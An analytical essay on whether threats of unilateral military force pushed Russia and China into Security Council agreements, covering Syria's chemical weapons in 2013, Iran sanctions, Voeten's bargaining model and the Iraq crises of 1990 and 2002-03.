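# Threats of unilateral military force as a driver of great-power diplomatic agreement

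## The Syrian and Iranian disputes and how to test what caused agreement

A threat of unilateral military force is a threat by one state, or by several acting together, to attack another without authorization from the United Nations Security Council. The threatened state (the target) feels the pressure first, but a great power that shields it diplomatically (its protector) may also accept a negotiated settlement it had refused before, to avoid an attack. American officials said this happened with Russia in 2013, when the United States was threatening to bomb Syria over its chemical weapons. The same question arises over Russian and Chinese votes on Iran, whose nuclear sites Israel and the United States threatened for years. It has also come up recently in debates on artificial intelligence, where some writers propose that rival states restrain one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

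### Syria's chemical weapons and Iran's nuclear programme

When civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, Bashar al-Assad's government had a large stock of chemical weapons, including the nerve agent sarin. President Barack Obama warned in 2012 that using them would cross a "red line". On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack struck Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, and ten days later Obama said he would carry out limited strikes on Syrian government targets once Congress approved. Russia, which together with China had vetoed three earlier draft resolutions on Syria, opposed the strikes. Syria, which had denied having chemical weapons, then admitted to them and offered to open the sites. Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to destroy the weapons on 14 September, and on 27 September the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, its first resolution on Syria in 17 months. Its main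 terms, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013), were that Syria had to let inspectors into any site, beginning by 1 October, and could not keep or make chemical weapons.

The Iranian dispute ran much longer. Iran enriches uranium, which can fuel power reactors at low concentrations and be used in a bomb at high ones. Iran called its programme peaceful, but Israel and the Western powers suspected it wanted at least the ability to build a weapon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not settle the matter because, as *Crossing the Red Line* (by Robinson, Diehl and Pack) points out, it forbids only the making of the weapon itself, and a state may legally go right up to that threshold. Israel made more open threats than the United States. In 2012 its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line on a chart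 at the United Nations to mark the stage of enrichment that Israel would not allow. American presidents said they were keeping the military option.

On 9 June 2010 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1929, which widened an arms embargo on Iran and tightened restrictions on finance and shipping, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010). Russia and China voted in favour. Brazil and Turkey, which had been trying to restart talks, voted against, and Peter Crail of the Arms Control Association noted that no Council member had opposed sanctions on Iran before. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. It made this deal with the P5+1, which comprises the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) and Germany. The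 Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231.

These cases involve different kinds of agreement. In 2010 the great powers agreed with one another to punish Iran, over Iran's objections, while in 2013 and 2015 the target was a party to the agreement. Russia also had different interests in the two targets. It wanted Assad to stay in power, whereas Margoev's *Dialogue on the Iranian Nuclear Program* (2025) describes Moscow as championing a right to peaceful nuclear energy without welcoming an Iranian bomb.

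### What a veto can stop

The United Nations' *Voting System* states that a substantive decision by the fifteen-member Security Council requires nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can therefore abstain, as Russia did in March 2011 on Resolution 1973, which authorized force in Libya. Resolutions 1929 and 2118 would have passed if Russia and China had abstained, so their decision to vote in favour also needs explaining.

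Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter lets the Security Council compel states to act. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace (Article 39), it can order measures short of force, such as cutting trade and communications (Article 41), and if it judges those inadequate it can take military action (Article 42). Because these powers are so strong, diplomats fight over whether a text invokes them. After the vote on Resolution 2118, John Kerry, the American secretary of state, said that Syrian non-compliance would bring Chapter VII measures. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, stressed that the Council had not acted under Chapter VII, that the text allowed no coercion, and that any violation would first have to be "100 per cent proven". Both positions had some basis, since the Council had promised Chapter VII measures but had not yet ordered any.

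Without Security Council authorisation, the UN Charter allows states to use force in self-defence against an armed attack (Article 51) and in very few other cases. Robinson, Diehl and Pack concluded that American strikes on Assad's forces would have been illegal under almost any scenario. Threatening such strikes may also be illegal, although the International Court of Justice declined to rule on threats that serve only to deter. They add that illegality makes a threat less believable, since the target may doubt that the threatening state will accept the damage to its reputation.

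A Russian veto can deny the United States the Security Council's permission to bomb Damascus, but the United States can bomb it anyway. In bargaining theory, a state's outside option is what it can do alone if talks fail. When that option is an attack, a state that vetoes every resolution to protect an ally may end up with the war it was trying to prevent.

### Deterrence, compellence and pressure on a third party

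Coercive diplomacy means backing a demand with a threat of force so that the other side complies without a war. The political scientist Alexander George, quoted in Brannen's *The Return of Coercive Diplomacy*, said the other side must find the threat both credible and painful enough to give way. A threat is credible when others believe the threatener will carry it out because acting would serve it better than doing nothing.

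A threat of force can be meant to stop someone from acting, which is deterrence, or to make someone act, which is compellence. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the difference with two cars in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A driver who wants to block a road can park across it and wait, leaving the other driver to decide whether to crash. A driver who wants to make a parked car move has a harder job, because he must drive at it so fast that he can no longer stop and only the other driver can prevent the collision. A deterrent threat can therefore stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply without giving it so much that it has no need to.

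Compellence also depends more than deterrence on assurance, the promise that the harm will not follow if the target complies. When a gunman says "Stop there and I won't shoot," the target can largely confirm the promise as the minutes pass without a shot. But if the demand is "Move back a mile and I won't shoot," the target must trust that the gunman will not want a second mile afterwards.

The United States made both deterrent and compellent threats against Syria. Obama's 2012 red line was meant to deter, and the Ghouta attack showed that it had failed. The strikes he announced in August 2013 were at first meant to punish Syria for Ghouta, but they became a compellent threat once Washington was willing to hold off in exchange for Syria's chemical weapons. That threat largely worked, which is unusual. Scholars generally expect compellence to be harder than deterrence. Micah Zenko's *Would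 the Syria Deal Be a Coercive Diplomacy Success?* (September 2013) cited two major studies in which coercive diplomacy succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, and a chapter by Jessica Chen Weiss, summarized in Columbia SIPA's *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025), puts the rate for compellence at 35 per cent.

In a 2025 book, Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf trace the success to Russia (reviewed in Quillen 2026, *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*). Obama had called for Assad to go and could not credibly promise to leave him in power. Assad also had reason to be wary of American promises because NATO had helped to overthrow Libya's Muammar Qaddafi after he gave up his weapons programmes. Russian backing gave Assad enough confidence to hand over most of his chemical weapons.

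The effect under study differs from both deterrence and compellence. In 2013 the United States threatened Syria, not Russia, and a strike would not have hit Russia directly. If the threat influenced Moscow, it did so because Moscow cared about the consequences of an attack on another state. The American threat's effect on Russian conduct is therefore separate from the effect of Russian conduct on Syrian compliance, though the two are easily confused. Jay Carney, the White House spokesman, confused them when he said that there was "no other explanation" for the change in either government. Yet, as Zenko observed, Russia might have warned Assad that it would cut off economic and military support, or promised him more of it. In either case, some of the pressure or inducement would have come from Moscow, and Moscow's reasons for applying it would still need explaining.

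### Five reasons to cooperate

Of the possible explanations, fear of an attack gives the threat the largest role. Quillen writes that Russia remembered Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, where American-led campaigns removed governments and left chaos, and feared the same for the Syrian government, its ally. On this account, Russia would cooperate to take away the reason for the strike.

But Russia and China had their own reasons to keep such weapons from spreading, regardless of any threat of force. They may also have lost patience. A protector loses some credibility when it defends a client, and it can lose the rest if the client lies to it or rejects its proposals. Or they may have agreed in return for something else. Diplomats speak of linkage when a state makes its help on one issue conditional on a concession elsewhere, for example Russian votes on Iran in return for American restraint on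 missile defence in Europe. States may also help without asking for a specific concession, in the hope that goodwill now will bring goodwill later, which the political scientist Robert Keohane named diffuse reciprocity. Finally, Russia and China have a veto only in the Security Council, and it loses some of its value each time another state uses force without the Council's approval. They might agree to a resolution mainly to keep the decision in the Council, where they can block it.

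If these are real alternatives, they should leave different traces.

| Reason for cooperating | Timing | Private statements | Terms demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avert an attack | The protector moves when an attack looks near, and its interest fades as the danger passes | Officials ask what would call the strikes off | A halt to the strikes; no wording that could license them later |
| Its own interest in non-proliferation | It moves on news about the weapons or the programme, with or without a threat, and keeps working after the threat has gone | Officials worry about theft, accidents or a nuclear-armed neighbour | Thorough inspection and removal, even where the target objects |
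| Anger at the target | It moves soon after the target deceives or defies it | Officials complain about the target, including to its enemies | Real penalties, with little effort to soften them |
| Side payments or better relations with Washington | It moves after an American offer, or while relations are improving | Officials name a price, or talk of credit they have earned | Concessions on unrelated issues |
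| Keeping decisions in the Security Council | It moves when another state is about to bypass the Council, whoever the target is | Officials talk about precedent | A Council resolution, and a fresh vote before any use of force |

The largest study to attempt such a test for Russia is Hanna Notte's Oxford thesis, *Russian-American Cooperation in the Middle East* (2017), which covers both the 2010 sanctions on Iran and the Syrian disarmament. Notte examined whether Russia's interests in the region or linkage to other business with Washington better explained its behavior. She found that regional interests in security, non-proliferation and trade were the main drivers, while status and the authority of the Security Council were secondary motives. She found sparse evidence of linkage, though plenty of hope for diffuse reciprocity, meaning unspecified favors in return later. That result weakens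 the idea of a direct trade, but it does not show how much the threats mattered, because she counts both fear of an American attack and fear of loose sarin as regional interests. Judging the effect of the threats requires separating these two fears, because if non-proliferation alone explains what Russia did, the threat was unnecessary.

The timing of the two resolutions helps test whether better relations between Moscow and Washington caused the agreements. Notte dates an improvement in relations from 2009 to the middle of 2011, the "reset" under Obama and Dmitry Medvedev, and a decline from then on. Resolution 1929 was adopted during the improvement and Resolution 2118 during the decline. Good relations could therefore have helped to produce Resolution 1929, but they can hardly have produced Resolution 2118. A wish to repair bad relations might have done so, but that is a weaker claim.

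Timing is less useful for showing what caused agreement over Syria and Iran. The attack on Ghouta made American strikes likely, and those strikes would have bypassed the Security Council. The attack also gave Russia cause to be angry with Assad and to worry about who controlled his weapons. Every explanation except side payments or better relations therefore predicts that Moscow would move in September 2013. Israel's threats against Iran rose and fell for years, so it is hard to attribute a single vote to any one of them. The terms of an agreement are often better evidence of its cause. A government that only wanted to stop the bombing could accept a private understanding that never reached the Council, while one that cared about the Council would insist on a resolution and would object even to a strike that did its ally little harm. Both motives depend on a threat of unilateral force, so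 evidence for either is evidence that the threat had an effect.

The absence of a side payment is weak evidence that Russia did not want one, because Russia could have asked quietly and received nothing. Drawing on work in psychology, Notte suggests that governments reward a concession when it seems to be a voluntary sacrifice. If American officials thought that Russia had no real alternative, they would have felt little need to repay its concession.

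Public statements rarely show what caused agreement, and there are too few private ones to settle much of the question. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told the Council in September 2013 that the region could not afford another war, and also that China, itself a past victim of chemical weapons, opposed them in all forms. His remarks fit two of the explanations equally well. The parties also have motives to mislead. As Zenko noted, the state that made the threat wants the credit, so that its next threat carries weight, and the state that gave way wants to deny that it was forced. Testimony that runs against these motives, such as a Russian official conceding that the strikes mattered or an American doubting it, deserves more weight.

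Notte interviewed more than 50 American officials and 20 Russian officials and experts. Her official sources in Moscow all worked, or had worked, for the Foreign Ministry, but a small circle around the president makes the final decisions. She therefore had to infer Russian motives from American perceptions, which she acknowledges is second best. Her thesis does not try to explain China's choices.

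Notte also chose only cases in which Russia cooperated. That suited her purpose, but anyone who studies only agreements will tend to find a threat behind each one. The remedy is to also examine the periods within each case when there was no cooperation. American and Russian experts were already discussing Syria's stockpile in 2012 and early 2013, but Notte would not call those talks cooperation. If Russia kept its position in months when Israel seemed close to attacking Iran, or made concessions when nobody expected a strike, that would be evidence against the threat as the cause.

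The causes may also have worked together. A Russian government that already wanted Syria's sarin secured might still have needed the prospect of American missile strikes before it would press Assad to give it up. The threat would then explain the timing of the agreement, and the older interest would explain why Moscow found disarmament acceptable.

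## How the option to act alone changes bargaining among veto powers

In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001), the political scientist Erik Voeten used game theory to work out when a superpower's option of acting alone gives it leverage over states with vetoes, and what sort of agreement results.

### Voeten's model

Voeten's game has three players. A superpower wants a strong intervention in some crisis, an ally wants a milder one, and a challenger wants little or none. Outcomes lie on a line from 0, the superpower's ideal, to 1, the challenger's. The ally's ideal, xA, and the status quo, xSQ, lie in between. Each state's loss is the distance between the outcome and its ideal, so a status quo of 0.8 gives the superpower a loss of 0.8.

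If the talks fail, the superpower can act alone and bring about the outcome 0. It then loses cA by acting without the ally and cC by acting without the challenger. These losses can include the troops, bases and money that the other states would have supplied, and damaged relations. The superpower can instead act jointly with the ally and avoid losing cA, but the outcome is then the ally's ideal, xA. Either threat is credible only if carrying it out would leave the superpower better off than the status quo. Voeten's first proposition links each credible threat to a range of possible agreements.

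| If talks fail, the superpower | Its total loss | Credible if | Agreements that become possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| acts alone | cA + cC | cA + cC < xSQ | from 0 to cA + cC |
| acts with the ally | xA + cC | xA + cC < xSQ | from xA to xA + cC |
| does nothing | xSQ | (neither threat is credible) | none; the status quo stands |

The superpower would reject any agreement worse for it than acting, which sets the upper end of each range. The challenger would reject any agreement worse for it than the superpower's action, which sets the lower end. When both threats are credible, the superpower prefers to act alone if cA is smaller than xA, because it then loses less by acting without the ally than by compromising with it.

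Suppose the status quo is 0.8 and the ally's ideal is 0.3. Acting without the ally adds 0.1 to the superpower's loss, and acting without the challenger adds 0.3. The superpower would lose 0.4 by acting alone, half of what it loses under the status quo, so its threat is credible. It would lose 0.6 by acting with the ally, so it prefers to act alone. Agreements from 0 to 0.4 become possible, although the challenger would veto all of them if the superpower could not act.

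The challenger can still get 0.4, its best outcome in the range from 0 to 0.4. It prefers the status quo to any outcome in that range, and the status quo continues during the talks. A challenger that is more patient than the superpower can therefore hold out for 0.4, the point at which the superpower gains nothing by walking away. This still raises the challenger's loss from 0.2 under the status quo to 0.6, but it accepts because its loss would be 1 if the superpower acted alone.

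Suppose the superpower's loss from acting without the ally rises to 0.2 and its loss from acting without the challenger rises to 0.7. It would then lose 0.9 by acting alone and 1.0 through joint action, both worse than the 0.8 it loses under the status quo. The challenger can therefore veto any change without fear of being bypassed, and the status quo stands.

The challenger therefore has reason to raise the cost of unilateral action, for instance by persuading other states to withhold bases or money. In the first example, if acting without the challenger cost 0.6 instead of 0.3, a patient challenger could hold out for 0.7. If the total cost reached 0.8, the challenger would not have to concede anything.

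### When the challenger doubts the threat

The analysis so far assumes that everyone knows the superpower's costs. In practice, a challenger has to guess them. The superpower cannot remove this uncertainty by declaring that it will attack, because it would say the same if it were bluffing.

Suppose the challenger does not know whether the superpower would lose 0.4 or 0.9 by acting alone. If the challenger accepts an agreement at 0.4, it is certain to lose 0.6. If it refuses, it loses 0.2 if the superpower was bluffing and 1 if it was not. Refusing therefore has the lower expected loss whenever the challenger puts the chance of an attack below one half. At a chance of 30 per cent, for example, the expected loss from refusing is 0.44. But if the superpower was not bluffing, it attacks, and both sides end up worse off than they would have been with an agreement at, say, 0.2. Voeten shows that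 such uncertainty can lead to unilateral action that every player wanted to avoid.

The superpower can also benefit when the challenger is unsure whether it would attack alone. If the challenger puts the chance of an attack at 70 per cent, its expected loss from refusing is 0.76, so it agrees to 0.4 even when the superpower would never have acted alone. The Council then authorizes an intervention that would not otherwise have taken place.

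### The Council's record in the 1990s

One of Voeten's cases is the Gulf crisis. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and on 29 November the Security Council adopted Resolution 678, which authorized member states to use "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait. The Soviet Union voted in favour and China abstained. According to Alexander Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), Moscow was an old ally of Iraq, and until the end of October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had called the use of force unacceptable.

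The terms were a compromise, as the model predicts. The United States wanted an early deadline for Iraq's withdrawal, the Soviet Union asked for 31 January 1991, and they settled on 15 January, which France had proposed. Washington had good reason to compromise. By November every European and Arab member of the coalition except Britain had made the Council's approval a condition of supporting an attack. The United States could still have attacked without approval, but with much less support. Thompson records that James Baker, the American secretary of state, also spent much of November offering concessions and side payments, so the threat was not the only inducement. Voeten's model cannot represent these offers because it places all outcomes on a single line.

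Haiti is a simpler case because the United States needed little help. In July 1994 the Council authorized an American-led force to restore Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, whom the army had overthrown in 1991. China, which generally objected to intervention in other states' internal affairs, abstained. Haiti was poor, weakly armed and close to Florida, so a veto would probably not have kept the Americans out. When a superpower can act alone this easily, it will accept only agreements close to its ideal, so a challenger can gain little by bargaining.

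Voeten found a similar pattern in the Council's votes from 1990 to 1998, in which powers that disliked an intervention tended to abstain instead of using the veto. In the model, they do not endorse the intervention because it leaves them worse off than the status quo did, and they do not block it because that might bring an intervention over which they would have no influence. Abstentions are weak evidence for this reasoning, though, because a state that cares little about a distant country, or wants to stay on good terms with Washington, would abstain too. And while the model explains why a state would not use its veto, it does not explain why the Soviet Union voted in favour in 1990 when it could have abstained as China did.

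Doubt about whether a threat will be carried out can cause bargaining to fail, as it may have over Kosovo. In March 1999 NATO, the Western military alliance, began bombing Serbia to stop its campaign against Kosovo's Albanians. Russia opposed authorizing the bombing, and the Council had not done so. Voeten's model can explain the failure to agree if Moscow underestimated the chance that NATO would act anyway. Moscow had reason for doubt, since NATO needed consensus among its nineteen members. Thompson notes that even during the war, the alliance modified the bombing to keep its members' support. But Russia may also have believed the threat and still refused. A government that expects to lose either way may prefer a war it opposed to one it approved, particularly when its own public sympathizes with the target. Voeten's model cannot explain such a refusal, because it assumes that no state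 gains or loses anything from the vote itself.

### Thompson's account of why a superpower goes to the Council

In the model, the United States asks for permission even when it can act alone because doing so saves the costs cA and cC. Thompson studies where those costs come from and reaches a different view of the Council. He argues that going to the Council conveys information to two foreign audiences.

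Foreign leaders want to know what else an attacker intends. In 1990 Arab governments feared permanent American domination of the Gulf, and Soviet officials doubted that American troops would leave Saudi Arabia afterwards. Promises could not settle such fears, but going to the UN Security Council could help. An attacker that does so has to give up some freedom of action, bargain over wording, wait for votes and expose itself to scrutiny, which a state with larger ambitions would be unwilling to do.

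Working through the Security Council delayed or restricted the United States several times. In August 1990 American and British ships let vessels through the embargo on Iraq for weeks while diplomats worked on a resolution to enforce it. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, wanted to stop the vessels at once and complained that going back to the Council would restrict the allies. The resolution adopted on 25 August did so. The United States had wanted permission to use "minimum" force, which it could have interpreted freely, but China, France and the Soviet Union insisted on measures suited to the specific circumstances. After driving Iraq from Kuwait in February 1991, President George H. W. Bush did not go on to Baghdad, partly because he felt bound by the Council's mandate.

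Foreign publics are the second audience. Most people do not follow distant conflicts closely, so they look for a shortcut to judge whether a war serves anyone besides the state that wants it. They learn little from the support of like-minded states and more from the approval of a body whose members usually disagree, just as a legislature learns more from a mixed committee's report than from one written by enthusiasts. François Mitterrand, the French president, thought Article 51 of the Charter already gave the war a sufficient legal basis, but he wanted a resolution anyway, telling Baker that 55 million French people were not international lawyers.

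Thompson compares the two wars against Iraq. About 70 per cent of Western Europeans supported intervention in October 1990, but only 19 per cent of Europeans did in a January 2003 poll, when there was no Council authorization. The comparison exaggerates the Council's effect, because in 1990 Iraq had just seized a neighbouring country. Another result from the 2003 polling, which covered thirty European countries, is more useful because it concerns a single war. Slovakia was the only country where more people favoured than opposed American intervention without the Council's approval. When people were asked whether their own country should take part with approval, supporters outnumbered opponents in fifteen countries.

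Thompson doubts the common scholarly view that the Council simply makes a war legitimate in people's eyes. In 325 pages of speeches from the four main Council debates on coercion in 1990, he found only one instance of a speaker approvingly calling the Council or its resolutions legitimate. He also points out that 75 per cent of the French approved of using force but only 42 per cent wanted France to take part, which looks more like calculation than a sense of duty. He concedes that the public probably responds to both kinds of reason.

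Voeten and Thompson disagree most about the value of a yes vote. For Voeten, a challenger may consent to an intervention it dislikes because the alternative is worse. Its consent then shows that it believed the threat, but is little evidence of whether the war is wise. Thompson's argument requires the Council to be a real obstacle, since the public would learn nothing from a vote that could go only one way. The accounts are compatible if a superpower can act alone but would suffer heavily for it, as in 1990. They then suggest different reasons for the Soviet vote. On Voeten's account, Moscow gave way because it feared an attack it could not influence, while on Thompson's it was also reassured that the attack would be limited. Gorbachev told Baker in early November that he had noticed the Americans were "not losing your cool", which fits Thompson's account better.

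### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Voeten's article predates the dispute that led to the second war against Iraq, so he could not have fitted his model to it. In 2002 President George W. Bush's administration was prepared to overthrow Saddam Hussein by itself, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq US Diplomacy* recounts, but Colin Powell, the secretary of state, persuaded Bush to seek the Security Council's backing. To get it, the administration presented its aim as disarmament instead of regime change. The drawbacks of acting alone were partly domestic. MERIP's *Using and Abusing the UN Redux* (2002) cites a September Gallup poll in which 79 per cent of Americans would support a war fought with allies but only 38 per cent would support one fought alone. Thompson argues that domestic pressure does not explain why powerful states go to the Security Council. These figures give some reason to doubt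 that for 2002, although the poll question was about allies, not the UN.

Britain, the ally of the United States, wanted Iraq disarmed and regarded regime change as a means to that end, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002*, part of the official British report on the war. France and Russia, the main challengers, objected that the first American and British draft seemed to automatically allow an attack if Iraq disobeyed. The third version passed unanimously on 8 November as Resolution 1441, after nearly eight weeks of talks, according to the Acronym Institute's *'Last Chance' for Peace as Inspectors Return to Iraq* (2002). The resolution required Iraq to admit weapons inspectors on much stricter terms and gave it a "final opportunity" to disarm.

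Four days after the vote, *A French-American Victory* (Vaïsse and Gordon, 2002) credited the agreement to the most unilateralist members of the administration, among them Vice-President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Vaïsse and Gordon thought these officials' threat to act without consulting the UN had made agreement on inspections possible. The two analysts welcomed the result as a victory for the Council, so they had no evident reason to flatter the people who had wanted to bypass it.

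French conduct also fits this pattern. An openDemocracy commentary described French diplomacy that autumn as an effort to involve other states in a process that Bush could have conducted alone. In explaining its vote, France said its "main and constant objective" had been to strengthen the Council's role and authority, a motive that also depends on a threat of unilateral force.

Security Council members agreed on the text of Resolution 1441 but not on what would follow from it. The Iraq Inquiry found deliberate ambiguities about how serious a violation had to be, who would judge it, and whether force would need a second resolution. The United States assured the other members that the text contained no automatic trigger and that the Council would discuss any violation. It added that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution would not stop a member state from enforcing earlier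 resolutions by itself. The ambiguity let France maintain that the Council would decide whether to use force, and let the United States maintain that it had conceded nothing.

Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, argued in September 2002 against two resolutions, since the second would give France and Russia a veto on military action. He also thought a two-stage approach would make war more likely, because Iraq would see it as weakness. Prime Minister Tony Blair spoke of a "Kosovo option" in case of an "unreasonable" veto, and assured Bush several times that Britain would use force if the Security Council failed to meet its responsibilities.

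Britain nevertheless sought a second resolution in early 2003, but the bargaining broke down. France, Germany and Russia thought that even a softened draft would authorize force, and the United States was unwilling to allow much more time. On 17 March the American and British governments gave up on a vote and, as RFE/RL (2003) reported, singled out France's threat of a veto. The French ambassador replied that a large majority of the Council opposed authorizing force while inspections were producing results.

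Accounts still differ on who was to blame. Sir Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, told the Iraq Inquiry that the French had known what they were agreeing to in November and later did not want to honour it. Blair complained of countries that would veto a resolution "whatever the circumstances", clearly referring to President Jacques Chirac's television interview of 10 March. A later commentary, *Alastair Campbell at the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry*, finds nothing in that interview that ruled out force permanently. Chirac acknowledged that American and British military pressure had achieved a shift, but he wanted the inspectors to advise on how long they needed.

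The American threat of force helped to produce an agreement in November 2002. It was even more credible by March 2003, when few governments can have thought that Bush was bluffing, but it failed to produce a second agreement. Doubt about American resolve may have caused the failure over Kosovo, but this one more likely happened because there was little left to bargain over. The administration had returned to regime change as its main goal, and a French vote in favour would have delayed the war by weeks at most. Voting against also had benefits, since the war was deeply unpopular in Europe, and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had won re-election in Germany by opposing it. Refusal also made the war more expensive. Thompson writes that the United States afterwards had considerable difficulty getting other states to help with peacekeeping and reconstruction.

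### What the model leaves out

The superpower in Voeten's model sits on the Council and can offer its own vote as part of a bargain. Israel, which threatened Iran, has no veto and was not one of the P5+1. An agreement among the permanent members does not bind Israel, so it would prevent an attack only if Israel finds the terms good enough or the United States restrains it. The other powers would have to guess the intentions of a government that was not part of the negotiations.

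The model also leaves out the target. The great powers choose an outcome, and it happens. This is roughly true of an invasion or an arms embargo, but inspectors can do little in a country that hides its weapons from them. A disarmament agreement therefore also needs the target's consent, which depends partly on assurance. Iraq agreed in principle to readmit inspectors on 16 September 2002, eight weeks before Resolution 1441, and the Iraq Inquiry judged that this was almost certainly a response to a speech Bush had given four days earlier. So the threat was already influencing Iraq while the powers were still arguing with one another. A protector with influence over the target, as Russia had over Syria in 2013, can offer to use that influence as well as its vote.

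Finally, only one side in the model can act alone. Suppose the challenger could also impose its ideal outcome of 1, at a loss of 0.3 to itself, and that each side expected its own action to succeed. The challenger would then refuse anything below 0.7. A superpower that could act at a loss of 0.4 would refuse anything above 0.4, so no agreement would satisfy both. On these assumptions, a bargain is possible only if the two losses add up to at least 1. Credible threats that both sides could carry out at little loss, such as two states might make against each other's AI projects, can therefore remove the room for agreement that a threat from one side creates.

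## Syria in 2013: why Russia moved after the American strike threat

In the Syrian dispute, only the United States could act alone. The American-Russian agreement to destroy Syria's chemical weapons came 24 days after the Ghouta attack. Whether the American threat of a strike produced that agreement depends largely on what Russian leaders believed at each point in those weeks.

### From Ghouta to Geneva

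The American government counted more than a thousand dead, including hundreds of children, in the sarin attack on Ghouta on 21 August. Washington blamed Assad's forces. Russia said that rebels had fired an improvised missile to provoke outside intervention. For about a week an American attack looked almost certain, and Britain and France seemed ready to join it. On 29 August the House of Commons voted against British participation. The White House published its intelligence on the Ghouta attack the next day.

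On 31 August Obama announced that he wanted to strike but would ask Congress first. The White House's *President Obama Speaks on Syria* (2013) described a limited action that would not be open-ended or involve American ground troops. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama calls for congressional approval for military strike on Syria* (2013) reported him saying that the forces were ready, that their readiness was "not time sensitive", and that he believed he could act without Congress. Congress was in recess, so a vote was more than a week away.

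Obama and Putin talked at the Group of 20 summit in St Petersburg on 6 September, and some officials say they discussed a deal on Syria's chemical weapons. Others trace the idea to a press conference in London on 9 September, where Kerry said that Assad could avert an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons within a week. Kerry was not proposing a plan, and The Independent quoted him as adding that Assad "isn't about to do it and it can't be done". Rebecca Hersman, then a Pentagon official, later spoke of a "whole mythology" about who had the idea first.

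Lavrov took Kerry at his word and within hours publicly urged Syria to put its chemical weapons under international control and have them destroyed. Syria's foreign minister, Walid Moallem, who was in Moscow, welcomed the proposal. Assad had just declined in an interview to confirm or deny that he had chemical weapons. Within a day or so, Moallem said that Syria would reveal where the weapons were, stop making them and admit inspectors.

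Obama then put off the vote in Congress. In his televised speech on 10 September, *Address to the Nation on the Situation in Syria*, Obama (2013) said he had resisted earlier calls for military action because force could not resolve another country's civil war, but that Ghouta had changed the situation. On 11 September Putin published an appeal to American readers for caution. Kerry and Lavrov met in Geneva the next day, and WBUR (2013) quoted Lavrov as saying that dismantling the weapons would make any strike on Syria unnecessary. That week Assad demanded on Russian television that the United States withdraw its threat before he complied.

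The United States and Russia reached agreement on 14 September, a few hours into the third day of talks, according to DW's *Deal struck on Syrian weapons* (2013). Syria would have to list its chemical weapons within a week and let inspectors into any site, and all the weapons were to be eliminated by the middle of 2014. The timetable was less firm than it looked, because international bodies would decide when the countdown to each deadline began, according to *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons*, an annotated copy of the agreement on the disarmament website The Trench. Syria took no part in the talks, but it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, on the day the two powers announced their terms.

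### What Russian officials said they feared

Notte interviewed Russian officials and diplomats in Moscow between 2015 and 2019. Several said the government had acted to prevent an attack. One former official told her that Moscow "very well knew that they were going to bomb". He had expected a large war, possibly involving Iran and Turkey, and compared Russia's role in September 2013 to a fire brigade's. A senior official said Russian intelligence had also warned of a French strike.

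Obama had promised a limited operation, not a regional war. Russian officials did not believe it would stay limited, because the campaign that overthrew Qaddafi in Libya had also begun with limited stated aims. In February 2012 Putin wrote that Russia would not allow the same in Syria. This fear predated the American threat by more than a year, and it helps explain why even a few days of cruise missile strikes seemed so dangerous. Zenko similarly argued that Assad may have expected far heavier strikes than Washington was planning, as the start of a campaign to remove him. The threat may therefore have worked because Russia and Assad feared a larger attack than the one Obama had threatened.

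Igor Ivanov, a former foreign minister, wrote in a Russian newspaper on 2 September that Russia and China could not assume a veto would stop a war, since the campaigns against Yugoslavia and Iraq had set precedents for bypassing the Security Council. He was describing the American outside option a week before Russia made its offer.

A Russian diplomat recalled that Syria had to be "convinced" to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that this was not easy. During the talks at the Russian Foreign Ministry, Syrian Foreign Minister Moallem was visibly unhappy and kept going out to the corridor to smoke. When the Syrians asked what they would get in return, the Russians told them that the Americans would not bomb them and that they would get nothing else.

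This account deserves weight because it contradicts the official Russian version, in which Assad gave up his weapons voluntarily. Another Russian diplomat told Notte that the Syrian government "had a gun to its head". But the exchange shows how Russia persuaded Syria, and Russia could have used that argument without being moved by it. The interviewees were also speaking at least two years after the events, and the second diplomat more than five. None of them belonged to Putin's inner circle.

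American officials gave the same account more confidently. Celeste Wallander, who handled Russia at the National Security Council, said there was no question that Putin took the threat seriously. Elizabeth Jones, the State Department's senior official for the Middle East, said the Russian ambassador in Washington, Sergey Kislyak, was clearly reporting that it was real. They had an interest in believing this. In September 2013, Matt Lee, a reporter for the Associated Press, pressed the State Department's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, on how she knew. Her answer, which Zenko quotes, was that Lavrov had become more willing to engage as the threat became public and an attack more likely. This argument depends on the timing of events, which does not fit it well.

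### Why the threat needed Russia to work

American threats had failed to deter Assad before Ghouta. Moran, Bowen and Knopf, whose book attributes the later success to Russian backing, explain the difference with three conditions: whether the target believes the threat, which side has more at stake, and whether the target trusts that complying will keep it safe. They think scholars and officials focus too much on the first. Assad was fighting for his survival, while the United States was enforcing a rule against chemical weapons. Since Obama had also called for him to go, Assad could expect American hostility whether or not he used sarin. More resolute speeches or a few more bombs would not have changed that calculation.

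In a 2025 interview with Sierra Abukins of Middlebury, Knopf said that American preparations after Ghouta made retaliation for another chemical attack much more likely, but "this didn't scare Assad so much as it scared the Russians." Russia had no other close partner left in the region. It told Assad that it could not protect him from an American intervention unless he surrendered the weapons, but would stand behind him if he did. The deal then became attractive to Assad because it tied Russia more closely to his survival.

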